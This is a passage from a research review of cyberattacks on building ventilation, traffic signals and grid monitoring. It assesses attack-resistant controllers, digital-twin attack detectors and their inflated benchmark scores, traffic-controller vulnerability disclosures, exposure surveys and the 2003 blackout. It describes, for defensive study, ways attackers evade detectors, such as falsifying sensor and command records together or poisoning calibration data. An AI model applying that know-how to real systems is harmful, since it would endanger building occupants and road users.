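Here *D* is a probability distribution of false readings, *E_D* is the average outcome under it, and *S* is the set of distributions whose readings would usually pass the fault rules. If the thermostat reports 24°C, for example, the controller avoids an airflow that would work well at exactly 24°C but badly at 23.5°C. This reduced the error under attack from 9.8 to 2.6 kW, and from 9.2 to 2.7 kW in a more detailed simulation of the same building.

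The protection depends on the choice of *S*. A narrow set leaves out larger falsifications of the sensor data, while a wide one makes the controller plan for extreme cases that may never happen. The calculation took about six seconds on a desktop computer, which fits within the 30 seconds between commands.

Xiao, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Tube-based Model Predictive Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, handle large false readings differently. Their controller stores its latest plan. If the next reading is too far from the predicted state, the controller ignores the reading and carries out the next stored command. It treats smaller errors as ordinary disturbances and leaves a safety margin for them.

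In a simulation of a building with one chiller, the typical error in following the power target was 15.3 with ordinary predictive control, 11.7 with Sun's earlier design and 8.8 with the new one. The new design's error was 25.4% lower than the earlier design's, and it needed about half as much computing time.

The test conditions favoured the new design. Sun's controller is meant for small changes that the fault rules miss, and it reduced the error by more than 70% against them. When Xiao and colleagues removed the limit on the size of the false readings, Sun's controller reduced the error by only 23%. A fair comparison would require tests with both small and large false readings.

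Xiao and colleagues also assume that attacks occur at random. In one of their examples, which does not involve a building, each reading has a 16.8% chance of being badly falsified, independently of the others. The chance that five particular readings in a row are all false is 0.168⁵, or about 1 in 7,400, so the controller stores a plan of only five steps. An attacker who controls the sensor can falsify every reading until the plan runs out. The building would then need a fallback state that does not depend on that sensor.

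Neither design has fresh air as its goal. If outdoor air makes up a fixed share of the supply, halving the airflow to meet a power target also halves the fresh air. A controller could follow the grid's target perfectly during an attack and still leave a meeting room stuffy.

### Fresh air, infection risk and learned controllers

An attacker who closes the outdoor air damper on a hot day leaves the chiller with less warm air to cool. The building uses less electricity and the rooms stay at the right temperature, but carbon dioxide and germs build up. This attack would look like an improvement by the energy and temperature measures in the office simulation. Sun notes that in some earlier studies, buildings under attack performed as well as normal or better on energy.

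Researchers could estimate the health effect from the airflow. The Wells–Riley equation, a standard model of airborne infection, gives a person's risk in a well-mixed room as

$$P = 1 - e^{-Iqpt/Q}$$

where *I* is the number of infectious people, *q* the rate at which each releases infectious doses, *p* the rate at which a person breathes, *t* the time spent in the room and *Q* the flow of clean air. In the classroom example, a false carbon dioxide reading cut the outdoor air from 300 to 187.5 litres per second. If a pupil's risk was 5% before, it would rise to 7.9%, assuming that outdoor air is the only thing that removes the germs. Filters would reduce both the risk and the effect of the attack.

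Recent work has concentrated on detection. *Event-Triggered GAT-LSTM Framework for Attack Detection in Heating, Ventilation, and Air Conditioning* (2025) uses records of equipment faults, including stuck dampers and biased temperature sensors, relabeled as attacks. Such records contain no information about when an attacker would choose to strike. *Enhancing Attack Detection Capabilities in BACnet/IP Networks Using Machine-Learning Models* (2026) examines attempts to block devices and tamper with their values over BACnet, a common building-equipment protocol that lets one device change values in another. It does not examine the resulting air quality.

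Saad Saoud's 2026 simulation measured carbon dioxide but did not include an attacker. None of these studies tested an attack on a learned ventilation controller in an occupied building and measured the air quality.

Researchers could fill much of this gap without putting anyone at risk. They could take a learned controller already used in a building, connect it to a hardware-in-the-loop testbed, falsify its carbon dioxide readings and record the outdoor airflow. Running the test with and without a minimum damper position in the local controller would show how much that limit protects occupants. They could then repeat the test in an empty classroom, releasing a measured amount of carbon dioxide to replace what pupils would exhale and adding a separate sensor that the attack cannot reach.

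## Tests of attack detectors

An owner who cannot keep every false reading out of a system needs to detect those that get in before they do much harm. A digital twin can help because it already predicts what each sensor should report. Researchers have tested many detectors built on this idea, mostly on recordings from water plants, and published high scores. Some of those scores are a poor guide to how a detector would perform in a working building or city.

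### From prediction to alarm

An attack detector predicts the next sensor reading from earlier readings and commands, compares the prediction with the actual reading, converts the difference (the residual) into a score, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Kreso and colleagues scored the last 60 residuals together and set the threshold so that 99% of scores from attack-free operation fell below it. With that threshold, about 1% of tests during attack-free operation should raise a false alarm.

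The detector was tested on recordings from two test plants, SWaT for water treatment and WADI for water distribution. On SWaT, it flagged 76.6% of the moments when an attack was under way (its recall), and 91.0% of its alarms were correct (its precision). On WADI, recall was 50.5% and precision 78.5%. One SWaT attack manipulated water levels in several stages over more than eight minutes. The detector raised an alarm after 43.5 seconds, compared with 88 seconds for TranAD, a neural network. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms. It would still miss attacks that leave every residual unchanged.

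### How many false alarms staff would receive

A detector that checks each sensor stream once a minute makes 1,440 checks a day, so even a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 14 false alarms per stream. At a site with 200 streams, that is 2,880 a day, or one every 30 seconds.

Precision also drops when attacks are rare. Suppose someone attacks one stream for an hour in a 30-day month, and the detector has the recall that Kreso and colleagues measured on SWaT. It would raise about 46 correct alarms and 431 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be correct.

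For 200 streams to produce only one false alarm a day, the false alarm rate would have to be one in 288,000 scores. An engineer would need about 200 days of clean data from a stream to expect even one score that extreme, so the threshold would be based on very little evidence. It is easier to require three alarms in a row. If errors were independent from minute to minute, the 200 streams would then produce a false alarm only every three or four days. But a sensor that reads wrongly at 10:00 usually still does at 10:01, so the real improvement would be smaller. Requiring three alarms would also make the detector miss brief attacks.

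Software can also combine all the streams into one score. This leaves far fewer tests that could give a wrong result, but an alarm shows only that something is wrong somewhere on the site.

### Recorded attacks and a degraded twin

Most detector studies use a few public datasets in which researchers attacked a plant, or a simulation of one, and labelled when each attack took place. *Digital Twin Degradation* (Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas, 2026) uses three of them. SWaT contains several days of normal operation followed by attacks that interfere with sensors and actuators, such as tank level gauges and valves. HAI comes from an industrial control system and includes attacks on sensors and control logic. BATADAL is a simulated water distribution network with only a few attacks.

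None of these datasets covers a building or a road. The level in a tank, like the carbon dioxide level in a classroom, depends on the balance of inflow and outflow. But a plant can meter its main flows, while nobody meters the carbon dioxide that pupils breathe out.

Kampourakis and colleagues tested whether a digital twin could still detect attacks when its data was poor. They trained it on normal operation, then delayed its inputs by ten time steps and removed some of them. The detector adds up small deviations over time and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. The researchers counted an attack as detected if at least one alarm sounded during it.

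| Dataset | Attacks caught, good data | False alarm starts per time step, good data | Attacks caught, degraded data | False alarm starts per time step, degraded data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 35 of 35 | 1.38% | 35 of 35 | 1.65% |
| HAI | 48 of 50 | 0.48% | 49 of 50 | 1.67% |
| BATADAL | 2 of 5 | 0.50% | 4 of 5 | 1.67% |

Judging by the false alarms, the detector appears to have raised alarms on degraded data almost as often as its settings allowed, whether or not there was an attack. Once an alarm starts, the software holds it for 10 steps and then blocks a new one for 50, so alarms can start at most once every 60 steps, or on 1.67% of steps. This is a simpler explanation than Kampourakis and colleagues' suggestion that degraded data can make some attacks easier to detect.

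An alarm raised every 60 steps, regardless of the data, would catch any attack that lasted at least that long, with an average delay of 30 steps. The reported average delay on SWaT with degraded data was 26 steps. The settings also make the detector very sensitive. If the scores were independent, normally distributed noise, the running total would pass the limit about every ten steps without an attack.

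The study's main result is a "reliability" of up to 98%, defined as the share of attacks caught multiplied by one minus the false-alarm rate. SWaT logs data once a second. If each time step is one second, a false-alarm rate of 1.65% means about 1,400 false alarms a day but lowers the reliability score by less than two percentage points.

### A mass-balance check beside the twin

*BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a network defence that keeps changing the addresses of industrial devices, so an intruder's map of the network goes out of date. Before each change, a learned digital twin of SWaT predicts how the plant will respond and blocks the change if water levels or acidity might leave their safe range. The defence pairs the twin with a fixed physical rule to guard against poisoned training data.

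The physical rule is that the volume of water in a tank must change by the inflow minus the outflow. The monitor calculates

$$r = \left|\frac{dV}{dt} - Q_{in} + Q_{out}\right|$$

where *V* is the volume according to the level sensor, and the two flows come from the recorded commands to the inlet valve and the pump. With the valve open, 2.5 cubic metres an hour flow in, and with the pump running, 1.8 flow out. The tank should therefore gain 0.7 cubic metres an hour. If a falsified sensor reports a steady level, *r* is 0.7, twice the alarm limit of 0.35.

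The software then compares this result with the twin. If the twin matches the sensors but the water does not balance, someone has probably falsified the readings in a way the twin has learned to treat as normal. If the twin suddenly stops matching the sensors while the water does balance, the twin is probably wrong.

In simulated attacks, an intruder altered 10% of the records used to retrain the twin. An attack counted as successful if the twin then approved a network change that took the plant out of its safe range. Attacks succeeded in 78.5% of trials without the combined check and 12.1% with it.

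An attacker can defeat both checks by changing the sensor readings and the command records together. In the example above, they could report a steady level and make the records show the valve closed and the pump off, so the false figures would agree while the real tank kept filling. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues exclude this attack from their threat model because it requires access to both the plant's data store and its control logic. A compromised supervisory gateway might provide both, so an owner has reason to check before excluding it. A flow meter that reports by a separate path would make this attack harder.

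The tests ran on an emulated network connected to a simulated plant, with no industrial hardware. The system flagged 94.2% of an intruder's misdirected network probes, which the study reports as its detection rate. This figure does not measure how well the system detects false sensor readings.

### Pedestrian counts in Melbourne

Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues, several of whom also worked on BALLAST, applied a similar balance to pedestrians in a digital twin of Melbourne's streets. They had hourly data from 2019 to 2024 and 58 usable counters. The counters covered 116 of 9,842 street segments (1.18%), with each direction of a street counted as a separate segment.

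People do not appear or vanish at a junction, except by entering or leaving places such as shops, stations and car parks. For each junction, therefore,

$$\sum \phi_{in} - \sum \phi_{out} = s$$

where *φ* is the flow on each connecting segment and *s* is the net number of people who leave the street there. The twin estimates *s*, but only within limits, because an unlimited *s* could explain away any mismatch. The detector adds violations of this rule to the ordinary prediction errors in a single hourly score for the whole city.

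The twin provides limited information about streets without counters. When the researchers hid ten counters and used the twin to estimate their readings, its errors were 23% smaller than those of a standard interpolation method. This advantage disappeared at locations more than four segments from a working counter.

To measure how much protection the conservation rule adds, the study defines an **attack margin**. Let *I* be the largest error an attacker can cause in the estimated flows without triggering the alarm, as a share of total flow. The margin is

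$$M = 1 - \frac{I_{with\ rule}}{I_{without\ rule}}$$

A margin of 0 means the rule made no difference, and a margin of 0.5 means it halved the worst error. With one compromised counter, the rule cut the worst error from 9.4% to 4.3%, a margin of 0.54. With 20 compromised counters, about a third of them, it cut the worst error from 62.8% to about 51%, a margin of 0.19.

The rule works best against attacks on only a few counters. If an attacker adds 200 people to one counter's reading, the twin has to place those people on the neighbouring streets too, where readings from uncompromised counters may not match. An attacker who controls 20 counters can fake readings that consistently show a crowd walking from one street to the next.

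These margins are estimates. The simulated attacker knew everything about the twin and the alarm threshold, but the search for the most damaging false data could have missed a worse attack, with or without the rule, so the true margins could be higher or lower.

Testing a detector only against simple attacks can miss a loss of protection. In one comparison, researchers replaced the street map with a network that linked nearby places. The detector still caught simple attacks almost as well, but with five compromised counters, the margin fell from 0.39 to 0.09.

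Detection was also slow. The table shows results for five compromised counters, with the conservation rule in use and false alarms in 1.1% of hours. The last row is calculated for a detector that raises alarms at random at the same rate.

| Attack | Median time to first alarm | No alarm within a week |
|---|---|---|
| Counts reduced by 20% | 13 hours | 2% |
| Replay of earlier counts | 15 hours | 3% |
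| Coordinated false flows | 31 hours | Not reported |
| False data optimised against the detector | 64 hours | Not reported |
| Bias that grows over 30 days | 79 hours | 26% |
| Random alarms, for comparison | 63 hours | 16% |

If alarms were random, the chance of hearing none for *n* hours would be 0.989 to the power *n*, which falls to one half after 63 hours. The detector clearly did better than chance on the first three attacks. The conservation rule accounts for much of the result on the coordinated attack, which took 95 hours to detect without it. But the results for the last two attacks look much like luck. False alarms tend to cluster in practice, so the time to reach one half would be somewhat longer than 63 hours. The researchers would need to run the detector over the same weeks without an attack to find out how much longer.

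### Scores that make weak detectors look good

Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number called F1, which is 1 for a perfect detector. Some first "point-adjust" the results, counting every moment of an attack as detected if the detector raises even one alarm during it.

Point adjustment favours detectors that raise frequent random alarms. If an attack lasts 500 minutes and a detector raises an alarm in a random 1% of minutes, it has a 99.3% chance of sounding at least once during the attack. Point adjustment then counts all 500 minutes as correctly detected. In the Melbourne study, every detector listed had a point-adjusted F1 between 0.91 and 0.96 against the optimised attack, but only between 0.11 and 0.57 on a stricter version of F1. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues published the adjusted scores only to show how they can mask poor performance.

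An average over several attacks can be just as misleading. *Enhancing Attack Detection Capabilities in BACnet/IP Networks Using Machine-Learning Models* tested five detectors on a simulated building network. The detector that did best on average had a mean F1 of 0.86. It scored 0.99 on floods of messages, which are easy to recognise from their volume, but 0.77 on sudden false sensor values and 0.68 on replayed values. About a third of its alarms in the sudden-value test were wrong.

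A different model detected the replay best, with an F1 of 0.73, but it missed more than 99% of the flood packets. The researchers chose each model's settings by testing them on the sudden-value attack, then included that attack in the final results. Those scores are therefore probably higher than the models would achieve on an unfamiliar attack.

*Event-Triggered GAT-LSTM Framework for Attack Detection in Heating, Ventilation, and Air Conditioning*, the ventilation study mentioned earlier, reports 98.8% accuracy, but its "attacks" include relabelled equipment faults such as dirty coils and too much or too little refrigerant. The researchers also trained the classifier on labelled examples of the same five attack types they tested it on. An owner would not have such examples of a new attack.

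Feng and Nekouei (2026) used this fault library again in *Graph-Native Attention Acceleration for Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*. They report an F1 of 0.982 on 49 cases, which include stuck dampers, blocked filters, dirty coils and temperature readings that are wrong by 2°C or 4°C. They treat the dirt and blockages as deliberate tampering. Someone could tamper with equipment in this way, but the data describes fixed conditions, and a real attacker could vary them. The results are good evidence that the software recognises broken equipment, but if a building used it as an intrusion alarm, it might report an ordinary fault such as a dirty coil as an attack.

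Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues note that recent work has questioned the use of SWaT, the most popular benchmark, for testing detectors, because flaws in the recorded data can inflate accuracy. Their evaluation of BALLAST uses SWaT as a model of a plant and does not depend on its attack labels.

### When the calibration data is not clean

Each of these twins must learn from a period of normal operation. The Melbourne study used the second half of 2022 to set its threshold and assumed that nobody had tampered with a counter during those months. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify this assumption and call it the weakest part of their method.

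A small amount of false data in the calibration set can make a detector miss many attack readings. Suppose 2% of the calibration readings come from an unnoticed attack and score higher than any normal reading. A threshold set to exceed 99% of all scores will then fall in the middle of the attack scores. If the attacker repeats the attack, about half of the false readings will go undetected.

A detector's threshold can become outdated even if it was set on clean data. The Melbourne researchers set one threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 1%, but the rate was 2.4% on later attack-free data. At the site with 200 streams, the same increase would raise false alarms from 2,880 to about 6,900 a day. The researchers lowered the rate to 1.1% by using a threshold that adjusts as new data arrives.

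The pandemic was a severe test of this method because pedestrian numbers fell by an order of magnitude from March 2020 to October 2021 without any attack. In the first month, the adaptive detector raised alarms in 42% of hours, compared with 83% for a fixed threshold. The adaptive detector took 19 days to return to normal, while the fixed threshold never did.

However, an adaptive threshold carries the same risk as retraining a model on recent data. If false data continued for several weeks, the threshold could adjust to it as it did to the pandemic. To guard against this, an owner could run a fixed older model alongside the adaptive one and investigate when their results diverge.

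### Telling a fault from an attack

An alarm shows that the sensor readings differ from the model's predictions, but staff still have to find out why. Kampourakis and colleagues do not try to separate attacks from poor data. BALLAST uses the speed of the change as a clue. If a difference between the digital twin and the sensors appears within an hour, it is treated as a possible attack, and if it grows over weeks, it is treated as wear. With this rule, staff could mistake a slow attack for wear or a sudden sensor failure for an attack.

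Wear could also trigger BALLAST's mass-balance alarm. A pump that has lost 20% of its capacity moves 0.36 cubic metres an hour less than the monitor's expected flow, which is just over the limit. If the twin has since learned the worn pump's behaviour, its predictions will match the sensor readings, and the software will wrongly report manipulated data. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues have not tested the monitor on worn equipment.

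Li, Ren and colleagues tested the distinction between faults and attacks directly in hardware-in-the-loop experiments, but with only two fault runs and two attack runs. These runs can show whether those particular faults and attacks leave different traces, but they are too few to estimate how often software would confuse faults with attacks in a building where dampers, valves and sensors can fail in dozens of ways.

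A real network provides evidence that is not in the temperature and airflow readings. A damper stuck shut by a broken linkage and one held shut by a false command have the same effect on the room. In the first case, the controller's records show commands to open the damper that did not move it. In the second, they may show an unexpected command to close and the account that sent it. But if the intruder used a contractor's stolen login, the command will appear to come from an authorised user, and staff will have to ask the contractor whether anyone was working on the system at the time.

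## Inspections of equipment in use and surveys of operators

An intruder who can log in to a controller can change its settings directly, without falsifying sensor readings. Simulations usually leave out the logins, radios and old software that determine whether this is possible. Researchers have therefore tested some of the equipment that cities and building owners buy, and in one case a signal network in daily use.

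### A radio network in Michigan

*Green Lights Forever* (Ghena, Beyer and colleagues, 2014), an early field test, examined just under 100 traffic signals in Michigan with the road agency's cooperation. The agency linked the signals by radio instead of cable because they covered such a large area. The radios did not encrypt their transmissions and still had their factory passwords. The controllers ran an old version of their software, with a known flaw that the manufacturer had already fixed in a newer version.

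The researchers connected to the network from more than half a mile away, without needing to open a cabinet, and reached a controller at another junction. This required a radio of the same model as the agency's, which suppliers do not usually sell to the public. One connection was enough to send commands to any signal on the network, and the team changed the lights on command at a real junction.

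The conflict monitor in the cabinet still blocked simultaneous green lights for crossing traffic and yellow lights that were too short. It did not block very short greens or a red light in every direction. An intruder could also trip the monitor deliberately, which would leave the lights flashing until a technician visited. Intruders could trip monitors remotely faster than technicians could drive out to reset them.

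Ghena and colleagues believed that many other cities' systems had similar weaknesses, partly because another researcher had found comparable flaws in a different vendor's equipment. This was reasonable, but tests on one network cannot show how common the weaknesses were in 2014, let alone now. The team also lacked the hardware to test false sensor data.

### Flaws disclosed in 2023 and 2024

CISA's *Econolite EOS (Update A)* (2023) describes two flaws in traffic signal control software used in the United States and Canada. Anyone who could reach the controller over a network could read certain files without a password, including one with weakly protected administrator login details. CISA warned that this could give a remote attacker full control of the lights. The flaws affect versions before 3.2.23, and CISA knew of no public attack tools for them.

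The 2024 case involved the Intelight X-1, an older controller. TechSpot reports that Andrew Lemon, of the security company Red Threat, found a way past its login and located about 30 vulnerable units on the internet. An attacker needed only an internet connection to change the signal timing, for example to three minutes of green one way and three seconds the other, though Lemon could not turn every light green.

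Intelight's parent company, Q-Free, responded with a lawyer's letter suggesting that Lemon's research might have broken anti-hacking laws. A spokesperson said the company had not made the affected controllers for almost ten years, conceded that some might still be in use, and invited customers to ask for guidance. Owners of equipment that old can realistically only take it off the internet or replace it.

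### Bench tests in Florida

Kourtellis, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities for Traffic Control Infrastructure*, tested one controller from each of six manufacturers for Florida's transportation department. They had full physical access to the controllers and set out to install the newest public software before testing. They checked each controller's manual, open network services, logins and encryption. They also scanned it for known flaws and flooded it with network traffic. To pass the flooding test, a controller had to keep running the lights, even if its screen or web page stopped working.

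The researchers counted 20 weaknesses. The table compares them with an earlier Florida project that tested older software from the same manufacturers.

| Manufacturer | Weaknesses in older software | Weaknesses in newer software | Manufacturer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Econolite | 6 | 3 | Fixed all three in a preview release |
| McCain | 3 | 1 | Confirmed receipt but never replied to the findings |
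| Q-Free (Intelight) | 7 | 1 | Promised to fix the last one by mid-2025 |
| Oriux | 5 | 5 | Promised some repairs by May 2025, gave no date for the rest |
| Yunex | 6 | 6 | Was preparing a patch for some, left the rest to customers |
| Cubic | 7 | 4 | Promised to fix all of them in early 2025 |

These totals depend on the counting method. For example, the researchers marked Yunex's controller in six categories of weakness but described three flaws when they wrote to the company.

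Kourtellis and colleagues confirmed the Econolite and Q-Free repairs by testing them, while the other repairs listed had only been promised. The researchers could not update the Q-Free controller's operating system using the company's files and instructions, so a Q-Free technician had to do it. The controller had six weaknesses before the update and one afterward. A city that tried the update without help could have been left with the flawed version.

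Software updated to fix one flaw can still have others. The Econolite software that the team tested, version 3.2.28, was newer than the versions covered by CISA's warning, but it had three other weaknesses in a remote login service. The preview release that fixed them was not yet public when the Florida report appeared in July 2025.

Yunex told the researchers that customers were responsible for switching off two insecure features or managing the risk. Kourtellis and colleagues argue that equipment should be secure as delivered, and doubt that switching off one of the features would stop the attack they found. Some problems are beyond a single manufacturer's control. Staff at the state's test laboratory pointed out that traffic equipment standards require an old network management protocol despite its poor security.

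The team also tested a traffic camera over a remote connection. The camera accepted a very common password, had no apparent way to lock an account after repeated failed logins, and allowed unencrypted connections by default. These weaknesses would matter more in a camera that also detects vehicles for the traffic signal.

Physical access let the researchers look for more flaws than an outsider could. These tests don't show whether an outsider could reach a controller on a Florida street. That depends on the city's network and the lock on the cabinet.

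### Building controllers in a Lucerne laboratory

*A test environment for evaluating the cybersecurity of building automation* (Marek, Oberli and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory in Lucerne, Switzerland, with 27 BACnet devices, including controllers, gateways, sensors and actuators. In this hardware-in-the-loop set-up, real controllers run a simulated building. One of the laboratory's six sites uses the secure version of BACnet.

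Security specialists attacked this equipment at a hackathon in February 2025 and found six types of flaw:

- web pages that could pass an attacker's commands to the device
- secret keys built into the software
- usernames and passwords built into the software
- file requests that could expose or delete protected files
- hardware test connections that could let someone bypass the login
- malformed BACnet messages that could crash a device

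An attacker has to touch a device to use its test connection, but can send it a malformed message from anywhere on the network that reaches it. An owner cannot change a password that the manufacturer built in, so the device needs new software or a barrier in front of it. Encrypting messages between devices would not remove the password.

The manufacturers were still working on fixes when the paper appeared, so Marek and colleagues withheld the product names and details. They do not say how many of the 27 devices had flaws, and one badly made product could account for several of the six types of flaw. The laboratory deliberately mixes manufacturers, while a typical building has many controllers from a single manufacturer, so one flaw could affect far more of a real building than of the laboratory.

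### How many building systems are exposed

Claroty's *State of CPS Security 2025* (2025) covers more than 467,000 building management devices in 529 organisations. Claroty, which sells security products for such devices, found that 75% of the organisations had devices with a "known exploited vulnerability", a flaw that attackers have already used somewhere.

The share of devices with such a flaw could be much lower than 75%, because the organisations had an average of 883 devices each. If such flaws were spread at random across one device in 500, an organisation of that size would have an 83% chance of having at least one affected device. Claroty's short account of its method does not explain how it chose the organisations. If they were mostly its customers, they may differ from other building owners.

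Another of Claroty's figures, 51%, has been reported with different meanings. Claroty's blog post gives it as the share of organisations whose building systems combine three problems: known exploited flaws, a link between those flaws and ransomware, and an insecure internet connection. That would be about 270 of the 529 organisations. The press release from Claroty (2025) applies the 51% only to organisations with known exploited flaws, which gives about 202, or 38% of the total.

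News reports differ on what the 51% figure measures. TechNadu's *Widespread Building Management System Flaws Exposed* gives it as the share of organisations with an insecure internet connection, whether or not they have the other two problems. SecurityBrief US reports that 51% of the systems were insecurely connected, which would be about 238,000 devices. That cannot be the number of devices with all three problems, because Claroty's press release puts those at 2% of devices within the affected organisations. Even if those organisations owned all 467,000 devices, 2% would be only about 9,300. The safest wording for the combined share is "between 38% and 51% of the organisations studied".

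*An Invisible Attack Surface* (2026), by the security vendor TrendAI, uses data from Shodan, a search engine for devices that answer on the public internet. TrendAI searched within one kilometre of 1,063 US data centres and found 73,847 results, of which 6,300 remained after it removed decoys and false matches. BACnet accounted for 58% of those 6,300. Each result is a combination of a device and a network service, so one device can appear more than once, and the 6,300 results came from 3,991 internet addresses.

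The one-kilometre radius is imprecise because Shodan places an internet address where the provider registered it, often in a city centre. The 6,300 results share 82 locations, and 925 of them have identical coordinates. TrendAI acknowledges that a device could be in the data centre, in the office next door or elsewhere in the provider's region, so proximity does not prove ownership. It argues that this strengthens its main finding, since the devices are real wherever they are. But because the devices aren't linked to particular sites, the count mostly shows that building systems in large American cities are on the internet.

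The same uncertainty affects TrendAI's comparison of old and new sites. TrendAI found exposed devices near 13.1% of data centres permitted since 2021 and 4.9% of those from before 2010, and suggests that builders now put speed ahead of security. Another possible explanation is that new data centres are closer to the points where providers register their addresses. The 16 devices made by Vertiv and Liebert are better evidence, because these companies specialise in cooling and power equipment for data centres.

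Exposure counts can also grow when researchers recognise more services. Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* (2026) describes a count by Palo Alto Networks, Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory that identified 19.6 million exposed OT devices and services on 1.77 million internet addresses in 2024. The number of devices and services had risen by 332% in a year and the number of addresses by 41.6%, so the average per address had roughly tripled. This could reflect better scanning as well as more equipment online.

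A reply to a scan proves that a device is reachable, but not that it controls anything important. The same model of controller might run a hospital's ventilation or sit unused in a workshop. A reply also does not show that an attack would succeed. TrendAI matched software versions to lists of known flaws and rated 15.3% of its results as critically vulnerable, without testing them. Kourtellis and colleagues found that scanners often flag flaws in features that a traffic controller does not use. A local limit, such as a minimum damper position, could also block the physical effect even if an intruder got in.

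Counts of internet-exposed devices also miss dangerous connections. The Michigan traffic signals were on a private radio network, so an internet search might not have found them. If a building's gateway opens an outgoing connection to a vendor's cloud, software in that cloud can send setpoints back over the same connection, even though no device in the building responds to an internet scan.

### What operators say about their own systems

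An internet scan cannot show whether an owner's AI software can write to control systems, so researchers survey the owners. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) reports on a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. The survey found that 37% of organisations use or are piloting AI for operational technology (OT) automation, production optimisation or process control. Among operational deployments, 26% can write data or commands to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Another 26% of answers were "unsure".

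If each organisation in the 37% has one deployment, about one organisation in ten knows that its AI can send commands, and about another one in ten does not know whether it can. This estimate is rough because the 37% includes pilots and the 26% may not.

Neither Help Net Security's article on the SANS survey *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026) nor SANS's own page for it gives the number of respondents or the recruitment method. The page advertises a sponsored webcast that SANS presented with a marketing director from OPSWAT, a security company. Without the sample size, readers can't tell how precise the figures for smaller groups are. If 200 organisations had answered, for example, 74 would be using or piloting AI, and the 26% of those whose AI can write to controllers would be about 19 organisations. Random variation alone would then put the true share anywhere from 16% to 36%. A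 larger sample would narrow that range but would not correct for bias in who chooses to answer a security survey.

The "unsure" answers are still useful, because people can reliably report their own uncertainty. The survey report also gives a plausible reason for it. A typical system combines products from an AI platform provider, a cloud host and an automation vendor, none of which documents whether the combined system can send commands.

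Other answers depend on things the respondents may not be able to observe. In the same survey, 58% said they had seen adaptive malware designed to evade OT detection, but only 18% were very confident that their tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack. Some respondents may have missed such malware, and others may have mistaken something more ordinary for it.

Answers also vary with the respondent's job. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) covers a separate SANS survey of 696 practitioners and a smaller group of security chiefs. Every chief who answered expected their plant to keep running if attackers took over the entire office network, and 62% of them were relying on temporary manual control. Only 15% of practitioners said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40% did not know. The two groups answered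 different questions, so the results do not strictly contradict each other. But only 14% of the chiefs reported routine technical testing, so most of them are relying on plans they do not regularly test.

In a third survey, only 11.9% of organisations had formally reviewed which AI decisions could directly affect equipment, safety systems or the continuity of operations, according to Nozomi Networks' announcement *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026). Just over a third had controls meant to protect their AI from manipulation, and 7.6% were very confident in those controls because they had tested them. Nozomi and another security company sponsored the survey, and the announcement gives no sample size. Companies that sell protection benefit from low figures, although respondents have little reason to understate their precautions.

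## Incident reports

Incident reports describe actual failures, unlike surveys, which record what owners expect of their systems. The best reports trace each step from the first failure to the physical effect, with evidence for each step. One of the most thorough is about an accident.

### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people, and some places had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs that afternoon's events from operators' logs, phone transcripts, simulations and tree remains under the power lines.

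The utility FirstEnergy and the Midwest ISO (MISO) both monitored the grid around Cleveland and Akron. FirstEnergy operated the lines, and MISO oversaw reliability across a wider region. MISO's state estimator normally fitted a mathematical model of the grid to live measurements every five minutes. Another program then checked whether the grid could survive the loss of one more line. Together, the two programs formed a decision-support system in advisory mode, much like what vendors now call a digital twin.

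The model required data on which lines were in service, but nobody had set up an automatic link to that data for two lines. The table shows how this gap and a separate failure at FirstEnergy overlapped.

| Time | MISO's grid model | FirstEnergy's alarms | Power lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | Fails because it includes a line that is out of service | Working | |
| 13:07 | Correct again, but automatic runs are still off | Working | |
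| 14:02 | Not running | Working | A line in southern Ohio touches a tree and shuts off |
| 14:14 | Not running | Stop without warning | |
| 14:40 | Staff discover that automatic runs are off, but the model then fails because of the line lost at 14:02 | Not working | |
| 15:05 | Failing | Not working | First FirstEnergy line shuts off |
| 15:32 | Failing | Not working | Second FirstEnergy line shuts off |
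| 15:41 | Works after staff correct the line's status | Not working | Third FirstEnergy line shuts off |
| 16:04 | Fully automatic again | Not working | |
| 16:06 | Working | Not working | Failures start to cascade |

The measurements reaching MISO were good enough to reveal an error in the model. In the equations given earlier, the matrix *H* no longer matched the network, so the residuals were too large and the software correctly marked its answer as unreliable. MISO then had no usable answer until someone found the wrong line status.

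Human mistakes made the gap longer. An analyst switched off the automatic runs while fixing the first problem, forgot to switch them back on and went to lunch. At 15:09, an operator wrongly told an engineer that the second line was in service, and the engineer spent another 20 minutes trying to fit the measurements to the wrong network.

At FirstEnergy, the alarm program stalled, and no system was in place to warn operators. Because they received no alarms, they assumed the grid was normal. The program moved to a backup server while still stalled, and that server failed too. Technicians restarted the main server and all its programs appeared to be running, but they did not ask the control room whether alarms were arriving.

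FirstEnergy's computers were still collecting accurate measurements and sending them to neighbouring organisations, but in its own control room some paper charts kept scrolling with their pens fixed at the last valid value. A neighbouring utility phoned at 14:32 about a line that had briefly shut off, and the FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report because it did not match the control room's information.

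The three FirstEnergy lines failed because they touched overgrown trees, while carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The Task Force documents these causal links well, with physical evidence of the tree contacts and transcripts showing what the operators knew.

It is less certain that a working grid model would have prevented the blackout. The line in southern Ohio had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's network, so it mattered only because its missing status disabled the model. The Task Force's simulations show that after 15:05, FirstEnergy's grid could no longer safely lose another line. A warning then would have left about an hour to act. But MISO missed other alarms it received about FirstEnergy's equipment, so its staff might have missed or misread a warning from the model too.

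### Stuxnet and fast16

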